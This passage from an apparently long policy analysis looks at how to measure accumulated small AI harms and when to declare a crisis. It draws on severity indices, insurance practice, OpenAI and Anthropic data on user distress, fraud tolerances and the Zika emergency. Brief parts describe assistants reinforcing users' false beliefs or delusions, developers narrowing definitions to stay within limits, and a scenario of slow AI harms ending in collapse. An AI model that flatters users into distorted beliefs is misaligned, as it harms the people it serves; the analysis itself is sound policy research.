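
*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for ratings that can only be put in order, where "severe" is worse than "moderate" by an unknown amount. It calculates a score, AIH, from human annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository. The score measures how concentrated each type of harm is across the ranked severity levels. Political and physical harms scored highest, and the ranking stayed stable when the researchers changed the order of severity or added errors to the annotations. The researchers conclude that these two types need urgent attention.

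AIH is a variation on the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. With numerical ratings, it becomes the ordinary Gini, which is 0 when every incident is equally severe and approaches 1 when a few incidents account for nearly all the severity. Four imaginary incidents show how this differs from a total:

| Ratings | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
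| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 8 | 0.375 |

Four equally severe catastrophes have a Gini coefficient of 0, the same as four equally trivial incidents. The update's harms are all level 1, so their Gini coefficient is also 0, however many there are.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the method to several ratings at once. It uses 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker, which has three ratings for each of ten types of harm, covering direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. With a single rating, a Lorenz curve shows how much of the total severity belongs to the least severe 10% of incidents, the least severe 20%, and so on. A Lorenz zonoid is a solid shape that does the same for several ratings together, and it gets fatter as severity becomes more unevenly spread across incidents.

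One of their indices summarises this unevenness in a number. For *n* rows of data, such as incidents, with *d* ratings each, it is

*R* = [1/(2*dn*²)] Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> √[Σ<sub>*s*</sub> (*a*<sub>*is*</sub> − *a*<sub>*js*</sub>)²/*ā*<sub>*s*</sub>²]

Here *a*<sub>*is*</sub> is row *i*'s value for rating *s*, and *ā*<sub>*s*</sub> is the average for that rating. The formula averages the distances between every pair of rows. Because it divides by *ā*<sub>*s*</sub>, doubling every value leaves *R* unchanged. Repeating every row a thousand times also leaves *R* unchanged.

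Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms scored highest, but they don't necessarily do the most damage. A type of harm can score highly because most incidents involve none of it and a few involve a lot, which is plausible for damage to the environment or to power lines. Giudici and colleagues say only that the results may help to identify categories worth a closer look.

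Neither method can serve as a cumulative threshold because neither depends on the amount of harm, but they could be useful alongside a total. A large total with a low concentration score would indicate that the harm consists of many similar small cases, so responders might look for one widespread fault instead of a few disasters.

### Extra weight for vulnerable people

A payment that arrives two weeks late may be a nuisance to one person and leave another without food. Gomez and colleagues found that regulators and developers agree that children and other vulnerable groups need more protection, but that no practical method exists for adjusting severity scores to reflect this.

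A simple way to adjust financial losses is to compare each loss with the person's income. A $500 loss is 5% of a year's income for someone who earns $10,000 and 1% for someone who earns $50,000, so the plan could multiply the poorer person's loss by five. If all 800 benefits claimants earn $10,000 and all 800 loan applicants earn $50,000, the month's losses rise from $800,000 to a weighted $2.4 million. That would move the composite from level 2 to level 3 on the MIT scale, although the scale's boundaries are in unweighted dollars and someone would have to reset them.

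Weights for physical harm can easily count the same thing twice. If an elderly patient stays ill for five days and a younger one recovers in one, the DALY formula already counts her case as five times as bad because it includes duration. Multiplying again for her age would overstate the harm. The case for a multiplier is stronger when the record misses some of the harm, as when a child can't describe what a chatbot did to her.

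A plan could also leave the counts unweighted and set a lower threshold for certain groups, such as 1,000 children instead of 10,000 people. Everyone could still see how many people the fault had harmed, whereas a weighted total of "10,000" might mean anything from 2,000 to 10,000 people. Either method needs a fairly narrow definition of "vulnerable", because one that includes every hospital patient just lowers the threshold for hospitals.

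### The UK's scale for cyber events

The CMC has had to solve several of these problems in practice. The insurance industry set it up in 2023, and it began rating events publicly in 2025, on a scale from 1 to 5 modelled on the one for hurricanes. A committee of experts chooses the category from a grid with two dimensions, total loss and spread. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) quotes the definitions:

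- **Spread** is the number of organisations that lose at least £1,000 in their UK operations because of the event.
- **Loss** is what the event costs those organisations, including interrupted business, the response to the incident and extortion, but not regulatory fines or apology payments.

An event that affects more than 136,000 organisations and costs more than £5 billion is Category 5. No event in the table below comes close. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* describes the 2024 trial that produced the ratings for CrowdStrike and Synnovis. The JLR details come from NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025).

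| Event | Estimated loss | Spread | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, July 2024 | not given | organisations across the country | 3 |
| Attack on Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals, June 2024 | £100 million to £1 billion | under 0.1% of the population | 2 |
| Attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op, spring 2025 | £270 million to £440 million | two retailers, with their suppliers and franchisees | 2 |
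| Attack on JLR, August 2025 | about £1.9 billion | over 5,000 organisations | 3 |

The retail attacks are the most useful precedent for grouping. *The financial impact of Marks & Spencer and Co-op cyberattacks* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the CMC treated the attacks on the two companies as one event because they happened at about the same time, used the same techniques and seemed to be the work of the same attackers. The CMC left out an attack on Harrods and others in the same period because too little was known about them. It grouped the attacks it could link without waiting for full information about the rest.

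Grouping made little difference to the rating, because Marks & Spencer alone forecast a loss of £300 million, which is already in the same band as the combined estimate. The CMC called the event "narrow and deep", as opposed to "shallow and broad". An AI fault that causes minor harm in 1,200 organisations would be very shallow and broad, and the CMC's rules fit such an event badly.

The CMC would never rate the update, mainly because the loss is too small. CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale* says a rating requires a potential loss above £100 million, more than one affected organisation and enough data. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* also starts the scale at £100 million, so the £100,000 minimum given by Computer Weekly is probably a mistake. The update costs people $9.6 million in a year, and little of that falls on the organisations unless they pay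 compensation.

The £1,000 minimum per organisation could also exclude small harms. If a fault cost each of a million small firms £900, the total would be £900 million, but the definition would count no affected organisations. A minimum like this keeps trivial losses out of the count, but it would defeat the purpose of a threshold meant to detect when such losses add up.

The CMC deliberately counts only money, which makes its ratings easier to check. It also means that the Synnovis incident, in which hospitals postponed operations and ran short of blood, ranks below one in which a carmaker lost production. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the committee, told Computer Weekly that most people would rather lose their personal data than lose access to medical care. Researchers derive health weights by asking people to make such choices, so the CMC could in principle use the answers to add a second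 scale for harm to people.

Its business surveys would transfer well to AI. Along with press reports, it polls businesses through the British Chambers of Commerce to find affected industries that nobody has written about, and it has planned fortnightly surveys of up to 40,000 firms through the national statistics office. A similar survey could collect counts of corrected summaries from a sample of hospitals and lenders, so not every deployer would have to report.

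The CMC aims to publish each rating within 30 days, which is useful for insurance but slow for an emergency. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) nevertheless proposes that the United States use similar ratings to release government aid. The country already has a fund for responding to serious cyber incidents but has never spent the money, in part because officials find the criteria hard to assess.

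### What insurers count as one event

Insurers have to define an event because the definition determines who pays. Suppose each of the 400 lenders in the example pays its refused applicants $500 each, or $12,000 a year in total, and has insurance with a $10,000 deductible per claim. If the policy treats each refusal as a separate claim, the insurer pays nothing. If it combines losses with the same cause, the insurer pays each lender $2,000, or $800,000 in total.

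The insurer may have its own insurance, called reinsurance, which might cover losses above $500,000 from any one event. If the update counts as one event, the reinsurer pays $300,000. If it counts as 400 events, one for each lender, the reinsurer pays nothing. So the insurer would prefer its customers' refusals to count as separate claims under their policies but as one event under its reinsurance.

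Contracts try to settle this with phrases such as "one event" or "one originating cause". In *Axa Re v Field* (1996), the House of Lords held that an event happens at a particular time and place, while an originating cause can be a continuing state of affairs. The release of CrowdStrike's faulty update may well be an event. A weakness that a model has had since its training might be an originating cause, but it is hard to say when or where it happened. Storm reinsurance often adds a time limit, such as 72 hours, which would work for CrowdStrike's update but exclude nearly all the harm from the summariser.

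The CMC's ratings are partly meant to avoid such disputes. As Leiserson explains, James Burns of the insurer CFC proposed that contracts refer to a public severity scale. A policy could exclude Category 5 events, and a reinsurance contract could start paying at a certain category. Both sides would then accept an outside body's decision about which losses belong together, though only for events big enough to get a rating.

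In November 2026, news outlets reported on an insurers' study of AI losses. The original is *The AI resilience challenge – Keeping AI-related risk manageable*, by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced it on 23 November, and Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, gives the details. The study distinguishes concentration, where companies rely on the same provider or model, from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail in similar ways. It sorts AI risks into four zones:

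| Zone | Losses |
|---|---|
| 1 | limited and understandable, so existing insurance can in principle cover them |
| 2 | an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once |
| 3 | errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability or decision pathways |
| 4 | systemic, with a scale and causes that are hardly possible to determine in advance |

The faulty update would probably start in zone 3, while each lender has a few odd refusals and nobody knows who is at fault, and move to zone 2 once investigators trace the refusals to it. Zurich expects risks to move between zones, but attributes this to changes in adoption, controls and the ability to recover.

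Levi (2026), in the Russian radio report *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки* ("Different AI services can make the same mistakes"), adds that insurers could pay several times over for cases that are really linked. According to Levi, the study also warns that AI losses could exceed the insurance market's capacity. In Cueto's milder account, insurance can't absorb every systemic loss, and especially large ones may need joint public and private schemes, like those for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

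The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It is good evidence of what one large insurer worries about, but it doesn't measure how often correlated AI losses happen. Claims data may not measure that soon either. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that AI losses are turning up under cyber, liability and directors' policies, so confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure. A government that based its threshold on insurers' totals would start with a figure that was too low and left out anyone without insurance.

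### Can trivial harms add up to a grave one?

All these methods assume that enough small harms can be as bad as a large one, which many philosophers dispute. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no individual viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. On this view, adding up the viewers' annoyance is a mistake, since nobody experiences the total.

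The same objection applies to the DALY figures. If 292,000 days of mild illness equal one death, a responder with one team should be indifferent between preventing the illnesses and saving the life, but most people would save the life regardless of the number of days.

Alastair Norcross defends adding up unlike harms in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, but people accept a higher one because it is convenient for many drivers. Accepting it would be indefensible if no amount of inconvenience could outweigh a death. A critic can answer that drivers accept a small risk to themselves in return for a benefit, which is different from letting an identifiable man suffer. The patients in the example also face a small risk, but they didn't choose the update and may not know the model exists.

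Another argument for adding up unlike harms moves in small steps from a severe harm to a mild one, with many more people affected at each step. A thousand people losing a leg may be worse than one death, and a much larger number of badly broken legs may be worse than the thousand lost ones. After enough steps, the harm is a day of feeling ill. Someone who accepts each step has to accept that enough sick days are worse than a death, or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Both conclusions are hard to accept, though many people are more confident that no number of sick days is worse than a death than they are that every step is right.

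Alex Voorhoeve takes a position between the two in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Roughly, smaller harms count against a larger one only if they are serious enough compared with it. Many lost legs could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. A response plan could apply this by keeping minor harms out of any ranking that includes deaths, while still adding them to one another.

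For the faulty update, that may be all a plan needs. The developer can withdraw it without anyone dying, and the harms of doing so are mostly minor too, such as extra work for hospital staff and the return of mistakes that the update had corrected. Even Scanlon's objection gives no reason to ignore numbers when the individual complaints are about equally serious. The objection would matter if an emergency over the summariser took investigators away from a fault that was killing people. A plan could prevent that by assigning staff to life-threatening cases first, however large the total of smaller harms.

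The objection is also weaker if declaring an emergency doesn't imply that the total harm is as bad as a disaster. Colds make far more than 2,400 people feel ill every month, but no government declares an emergency over them, because hospitals, companies and ministries couldn't stop them by acting together. Joint action might stop the harm from the update. A hospital can't change the model, a health regulator can't give orders to lenders, and correcting the records in 1,200 organisations could require all of them to act on the same information. A government could justify a declaration by the need for joint action, provided the total harm was large enough to warrant the effort.

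## Harms with no start or end

In the invented example, the extra harm began with an update and would stop when the developer withdrew it. Some harms have no such dates. A lonely man may come to rely on a chatbot over a year of pleasant conversations, and no one could name the day it became a problem. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning a continuing low-level harm across a large population, with no clear start or end. Their other examples are slow manipulation and the gradual erosion of reliable information.

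Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give a hypothetical example of how such a harm might build up. A user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic and plausible. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps offering them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others. A reviewer who checked the answers one by one would pass them all. Counting the answers would not help much either, because their order matters. A suggestion can be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. Li and colleagues point out that repetition can also help people learn or feel supported.

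### An alarm that always sounds, or never does

If a plan escalates any harm confirmed in two or more countries, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would meet that condition every day. Officials who responded each time would be in a permanent state of emergency and learn nothing new from the alarm, but if they waited for a distinct event, they would never act. Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their framework on psychological harm to chatbot users.

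Grouping the cases into a composite incident doesn't give the harm an end point. New cases arrive daily, so a 30-day window that restarts with each case never closes, and the incident grows for as long as the product exists. Officials need to know whether the harm is getting worse, so they have to measure it.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate percentage estimates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT users. Irina Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder, a technology news site, used that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

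| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| A mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Later papers sometimes merge the first two rows. Gomez and colleagues write that about 0.07% of users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania *or suicidal ideation*, which leaves out most of the people in the second row. Adding the two rows could count some people twice, because OpenAI says that some show more than one sign. The combined share for psychosis, mania and suicide is between 0.15% and 0.22%, or 1.2 million to 1.76 million people.

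These figures are also weekly, so they don't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 560,000 people had symptoms every week, the yearly total would be 560,000. If each person had symptoms for four weeks and then recovered, it would be about 7.3 million. The first pattern calls for long-term care, and the second suggests that something keeps making new people ill.

Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.02% of users have signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag about 0.07% of all users, and nearly three quarters of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives, but its announcement doesn't give a number.

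### What Anthropic counted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case of the first type, Claude might confirm somebody's delusion about a government plot. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases as follows:

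| Potential for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) |
| distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |

The 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted *people* who showed signs of illness in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted *conversations* in which Claude's answers could mislead someone. A person who has 20 conversations in a week could be counted up to 20 times by Sharma and colleagues but only once by OpenAI.

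Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody did next. They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have taken an action that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

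The ratings are less exact than the decimals make them look. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe". Moderate distortion of reality was about five times as common as severe. If the model had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe ratings.

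Gomez and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate and severe cases became more common in that sample, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The 1.5 million conversations all come from one week, so they can't show a change over time.

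A change in which conversations people rate could produce such a rise by itself. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, and 500 of the others are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model reduces those complaints to 100, only 600 conversations are rated, and the same 20 make up 3.3% of them instead of 2%. Sharma and colleagues list this among several possible explanations. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it happened over several months, so they doubt that the release alone explains it.

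The ratings also show why officials can't rely on complaints to reveal a standing condition. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Even those who appeared to have adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations favourably.

### Did the chatbot cause the distress?

Neither company's figures show whether its chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are unwell. Some of the 560,000 people would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT. The chatbot may have made others' symptoms worse, or persuaded them to see a doctor. Li and colleagues describe a user who becomes more isolated. The assistant may have contributed, or she may have turned to it because she was already isolated, or both. They also mention research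 in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions.

An investigator can trace a faulty update by comparing the rates of harm before and after its release. This comparison is difficult when the harm has built up since the product's launch and the users have changed. A developer could instead run a randomised trial, giving half of a group of volunteers a version that does more to discourage dependence and comparing the two halves after six months. Anthropic says that such trials, along with interviews and studies that follow people across many conversations, would give a fuller picture.

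A developer can more easily measure how the model behaves towards people in distress. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health, and by about 80% where people showed emotional reliance. These figures don't measure whether fewer people became ill. OpenAI also doesn't say how common bad answers had been in ordinary use, so outsiders can't work out how many people the change helped.

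### Setting a tolerance

Gomez and colleagues propose that officials respond to abnormal changes in a standing condition, since its presence is already known. They call this tolerance-based monitoring. A tolerance is a limit, set in advance, on how far a continuing harm may rise before someone must act.

Developers would first have to agree on what to count. At present, a regulator can't combine OpenAI's figures for "emotional attachment" with Anthropic's for distorted beliefs, or tell which company's users are worse off. Developers would also have to measure continuously, since both companies' published studies have been one-offs. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to measure the trend. A regulator that wants a baseline for next year therefore has to start collecting data now.

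The last step is to set limits. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting on a sudden spike, a sustained rise, or a crossing of a fixed threshold. The limits should cover severity and distribution as well as the overall rate, because the overall rate can hide a serious change. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's 800 million users, and 0.07% of both teenagers and adults are in distress each week. If the rate quadruples to 0.28% among teenagers and falls to 0.047% among adults, the overall rate is still 0.07%, but 168,000 more teenagers are in distress each week.

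If nobody else sets the limits, each developer will in effect set its own. Developers also hold nearly all the data, so they can easily stay within a limit by narrowing the definition of distress, unless someone outside can check how they count cases.

### How payment firms keep fraud within a limit

Payment firms lose money to fraud every day, so an emergency response to each case would make no sense. EU payment rules instead limit the rate of fraud. Customers normally have to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. The chapter of the rules called *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* lets a firm skip this check for low-risk online payments if its fraud rate is no higher than a fixed reference rate. The firm calculates its rate by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of the same type over 90 days.

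One reference rate, cited in a question to the European Banking Authority, is 0.06%, for payments of up to €250. With that limit, a year might look like this:

| Quarter | Fraud rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | none |
| 2 | 0.07% | the firm must tell the authorities at once how it will reduce fraud |
| 3 | 0.08% | after two quarters above the limit, the firm must stop skipping the check |
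| 4 | 0.05% | the firm may start skipping the check again, once it has shown that its rate is back within the limit |

Most of this would transfer well to AI. The consequences are milder than an emergency, they grow if the problem continues, and the firm knows them in advance. Auditors also check the calculation. A chatbot developer that exceeded its tolerance might first have to explain why, and after a second bad quarter, switch off a feature such as long-term memory for users under 18.

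Late discovery complicates even the reporting of fraud. The European Banking Authority says firms must count a fraudulent payment in the quarter when it took place. If they discover it later, they must check whether that quarter was in fact over the limit. But a fraudulent payment has a date and an amount, and the customer usually wants to report it. Someone who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot has no date to report and may take years to realise what has happened.

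The same rules also limit small payments that add up. A firm can let a customer make contactless payments of up to €50 without an identity check, but only while her payments since the last check total no more than €150, or number no more than five. A chatbot could have a similar limit for each user, such as a prompt to talk to somebody else after a certain number of conversations about the same crisis. This would help with a weakness that Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards, which mostly examine one exchange at a time.

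### The Bank of England's impact tolerances

Gomez and colleagues' other main precedent fits less well. *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, explains what the regulator expects of banks and insurers. A firm must set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption it can tolerate, measured in time and sometimes in other ways. If a payment service could be down for five days before threatening the country's financial stability, the firm should set its tolerance at five days or less.

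The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore how often it might. The tolerance applies to a single disruption, so a bank with a tolerance of 24 hours could lose the same service for 23 hours every week without exceeding it. A tolerance set in hours also can't be applied to a harm with no start, because there is no point from which to count.

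However, a tolerance can combine a level with a length of time, such as a service running below a certain percentage of its normal capacity for a set period. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a rate of distress above 0.09% for more than four weeks. The Authority also says a tolerance should not force a firm into inappropriate action during a disruption. This matters for emotional dependence, because suddenly withdrawing a chatbot could badly upset some of the people a regulator wanted to protect.

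### A rate or a count?

Suppose ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion. If 0.07% of them still showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 840,000 people, 280,000 more than in October 2025. This would exceed officials' tolerance if they had set it at 700,000 people, but not if they had set it at 0.08% of users. The table uses both of these limits, which are invented.

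| | Weekly users | Rate | People | Over the rate limit? | Over the count limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 0.07% | 560,000 | no | no |
| More users, same rate | 1.2 billion | 0.07% | 840,000 | no | yes |
| More users, lower rate | 1.2 billion | 0.05% | 600,000 | no | no |
| Fewer users, higher rate | 500 million | 0.10% | 500,000 | yes | no |

Officials need both a rate limit, on the share of users harmed, and a count limit, on the number harmed. The rate limit is better for judging whether the product has become more dangerous, while the count limit is better for planning because the workload of clinics and crisis lines depends on how many people need help. If officials used only a rate limit, a popular product could bring any number of people into distress without exceeding it, as long as the product grew fast enough. A count limit alone would miss a small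 chatbot that harmed a large share of its users.

A falling rate can also mislead, because it can fall without any improvement among existing users. The rate in the third row would fall in the same way if the original 800 million users stayed at 0.07% and the 400 million new ones had a rate of 0.01%. The developer could rule this out by reporting the rate separately for people who joined in different years.

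### When the baseline moves

Many alarms compare the latest figure with a recent average. This works for a sudden jump, but a slow rise pulls the average up with it. Suppose the rate of distress starts at 0.07% and grows by 2% a month, and the alarm sounds when the rate is 25% above the baseline.

| After | Rate | Above the previous 12 months' average | Above the original 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
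| 1 year | 0.089% | 13% | 27% |
| 3 years | 0.143% | 13% | 104% |
| 5 years | 0.230% | 13% | 228% |

The alarm with the moving baseline never sounds, although the rate more than triples. Even growth of 3.5% a month, or about 51% a year, would not set it off. With the baseline fixed at 0.07%, the alarm sounds in the twelfth month. A CUSUM has the same weakness if its operators keep updating the level they expect.

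But a fixed baseline becomes outdated. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and tools will change. If the old detector caught 60% of real cases and a new one catches 90%, the measured rate jumps from 0.07% to 0.105% and triggers the alarm, even though users' health hasn't changed. A fixed limit can also become too high. If a developer reduces bad responses by 65%, as OpenAI estimates it did, a limit based on the old level would let bad responses almost triple before anyone had to act.

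A plan could use a moving baseline to catch sudden jumps and a fixed ceiling to catch slow growth. The developer could lower the ceiling whenever the product improves. When it changes its detector, it could run the old and new versions together for a month and use the difference to adjust the earlier figures. The starting level also needs a separate justification, because a rate of 0.07% may be normal for ChatGPT without being acceptable.

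### Could slow harms end in catastrophe?

So far, the worst outcome of a standing condition has been many people in distress. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that slow harms could do far more damage. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most writing on such risks from AI describes one decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine taking control. Kasirzadeh proposes a second path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

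Her argument depends on the disruptions interacting. Manipulation makes people distrust the news, so governments find it harder to coordinate a response to a cyberattack. Lost jobs and surveillance add to the distrust. Each disruption leaves institutions less able to correct the next. In her 2040 scenario, these problems have been growing for years when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

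A gradual change can lead to a sudden failure, as on a crisis line with one counsellor and calls that last ten minutes on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, callers wait an average of 40 minutes if the counsellor is busy 80% of the time, and more than three hours if she is busy 95% of the time. A lasting 5% increase in calls would lengthen the 40-minute wait to about 53 minutes and the three-hour wait to more than 60 hours. If distress among chatbot users had slowly used up the line's spare capacity, a small further increase in calls could overwhelm it.

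The step from an overloaded crisis line to the end of civilisation is much harder to defend. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis relies on critical thresholds, but she leaves locating them to other work. She also acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate models of how the disruptions worsen each other. Without this work, nobody can say whether society is close to a threshold, or whether it has one. Societies also adapt to slow problems, sometimes because the slowness gives people time to notice them, just as a crisis line can hire a second counsellor.

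Her scenario also doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation. She argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the attack she describes causes blackouts across three continents, which would be a disaster even for a society with healthy institutions. A more persuasive scenario would start with a shock that societies have survived before and show why a weakened society could not survive it.

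Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but it is weak evidence for irreversible collapse because most of the disrupted systems recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to improve monitoring. This justifies trying, but doesn't show that such monitoring would work.

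Her practical proposal doesn't depend on the catastrophe. She wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. If spare capacity matters as much as she thinks, these bodies should track it along with the harm. The number of distressed users could be a less useful warning than a crisis line's waiting time, which the line already records.

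## Declaring a crisis when no single event is severe

Better monitoring can reveal a harm without giving anyone the power to stop it. In the invented example, a central office might learn within days that reports about one summariser have tripled. But the office might have no power to make the developer name its customers or withdraw the update. A declaration could let officials:

- combine the reports that health, financial and welfare authorities hold separately
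- make the developer and its vendors disclose who uses the model, how much, and when each customer received the update
- warn every deployer, including those that have noticed nothing wrong
- have the developer restore the old version or, failing that, suspend the model

Declaring a crisis brings emergency powers only if a law attaches them to the declaration. In late 2026 a US senator declared AI a national emergency, but this started no emergency measures. Only the president can legally declare one, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

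Officials also need to be ready to use their powers. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, and judged that it would have to prepare for all but one of them beforehand. Each had at most two ratings, so this result is tentative. They also advise choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis before it happens, which would take little effort. This would help with the summariser, because no ordinary regulator covers all of hospitals, lenders and benefits offices.

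### What officials should be able to show

A large number of victims isn't enough to justify emergency powers. Officials should also be able to show that the incidents form a recognisable group and probably share a cause, that harm is still accumulating, and that organisations or regulators can't deliver the remedy by acting separately.

| | The faulty update | The same model's everyday errors | Distress among chatbot users |
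|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable group? | yes: summaries with reversed meanings | no: many unrelated errors | roughly |
| Probable common cause? | yes | no | unclear |
| Still accumulating? | yes: 2,400 harms a month | yes: 1,200 harms a month | yes |
| Does the remedy need joint action? | yes, if the developer disputes the finding | no | unclear: each developer can change its own chatbot |

The everyday errors cause 14,400 harms a year, six times as many as the update causes in its first month. But they come from many different faults, so there is no single thing an emergency order could withdraw. Accuracy standards, audits and compensation would help more, and governments can introduce those through ordinary lawmaking, with time to consult the people affected.

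Ordinary regulation is also the better response to harm that has stopped. If the developer has withdrawn the update, even a year's total of 28,800 harms is mainly a matter for regulators and courts. An exception would be the wrong sentences left in patients' records, which a hospital can't easily find unless it knows when it was using the faulty version.

Gomez and colleagues reserve international action for cases where a national response alone is not enough, for example because a country has no legal way to compel a developer based abroad. The same test works for regulators within one country. The update would not meet that test if the developer withdrew it at the first complaint.

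### The Zika emergency of 2016

The closest precedent for declaring a crisis over scattered cases with an unproven cause comes from public health. In October 2015, doctors in Recife, in north-east Brazil, noticed a rise in microcephaly, a condition in which a baby's head is abnormally small, often because the brain has not developed properly. Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, had recently emerged in the country. According to *Risk of microcephaly after Zika virus infection in Brazil, 2015 to 2016*, researchers suspected the virus because the cases clustered in time and there was no other explanation. Brazil declared a national emergency on 11 November.

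On 1 February 2016, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international public health emergency after 18 experts and advisers met by teleconference for less than four hours that afternoon. They considered a causal link between Zika infection during pregnancy and microcephaly in newborns "strongly suspected, though not yet scientifically proven", according to WHO (2016). They recommended a declaration anyway, partly so that countries would investigate the link together.

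WHO's International Health Regulations allow for this kind of uncertainty. As Gomez and colleagues explain, a country deciding whether to notify WHO asks if an event is "caused by or associated with" a disease, so it doesn't need to confirm the cause. It then considers whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread internationally, or could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If two of the answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. Under a similar test for AI, one patient's bad summary would not qualify, but the faulty update would probably count as unusual and, if the model had customers abroad, as likely to spread internationally.

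WHO declared an emergency over the cluster of microcephaly and other neurological disorders, not over the Zika virus, so the declaration would have remained valid if research had shown that the virus was not the cause. A declaration about the summariser could likewise name "a rise in summaries with reversed meanings" instead of the developer's product. Officials could then demand data from record-software vendors and cloud companies as well, and the developer would suffer less if the fault turned out to be somebody else's.

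The measures also reflected the uncertainty. WHO's statement of 1 February 2016 called for standardised monitoring of both disorders, research into their cause, rapid sharing of data, and, as a precaution, mosquito control and advice for pregnant women. It advised against any restrictions on travel or trade. Most of these steps would have been useful even if Zika had been harmless, since the same mosquitoes spread dengue. The committee then met four more times that year, and its main decisions followed the evidence:

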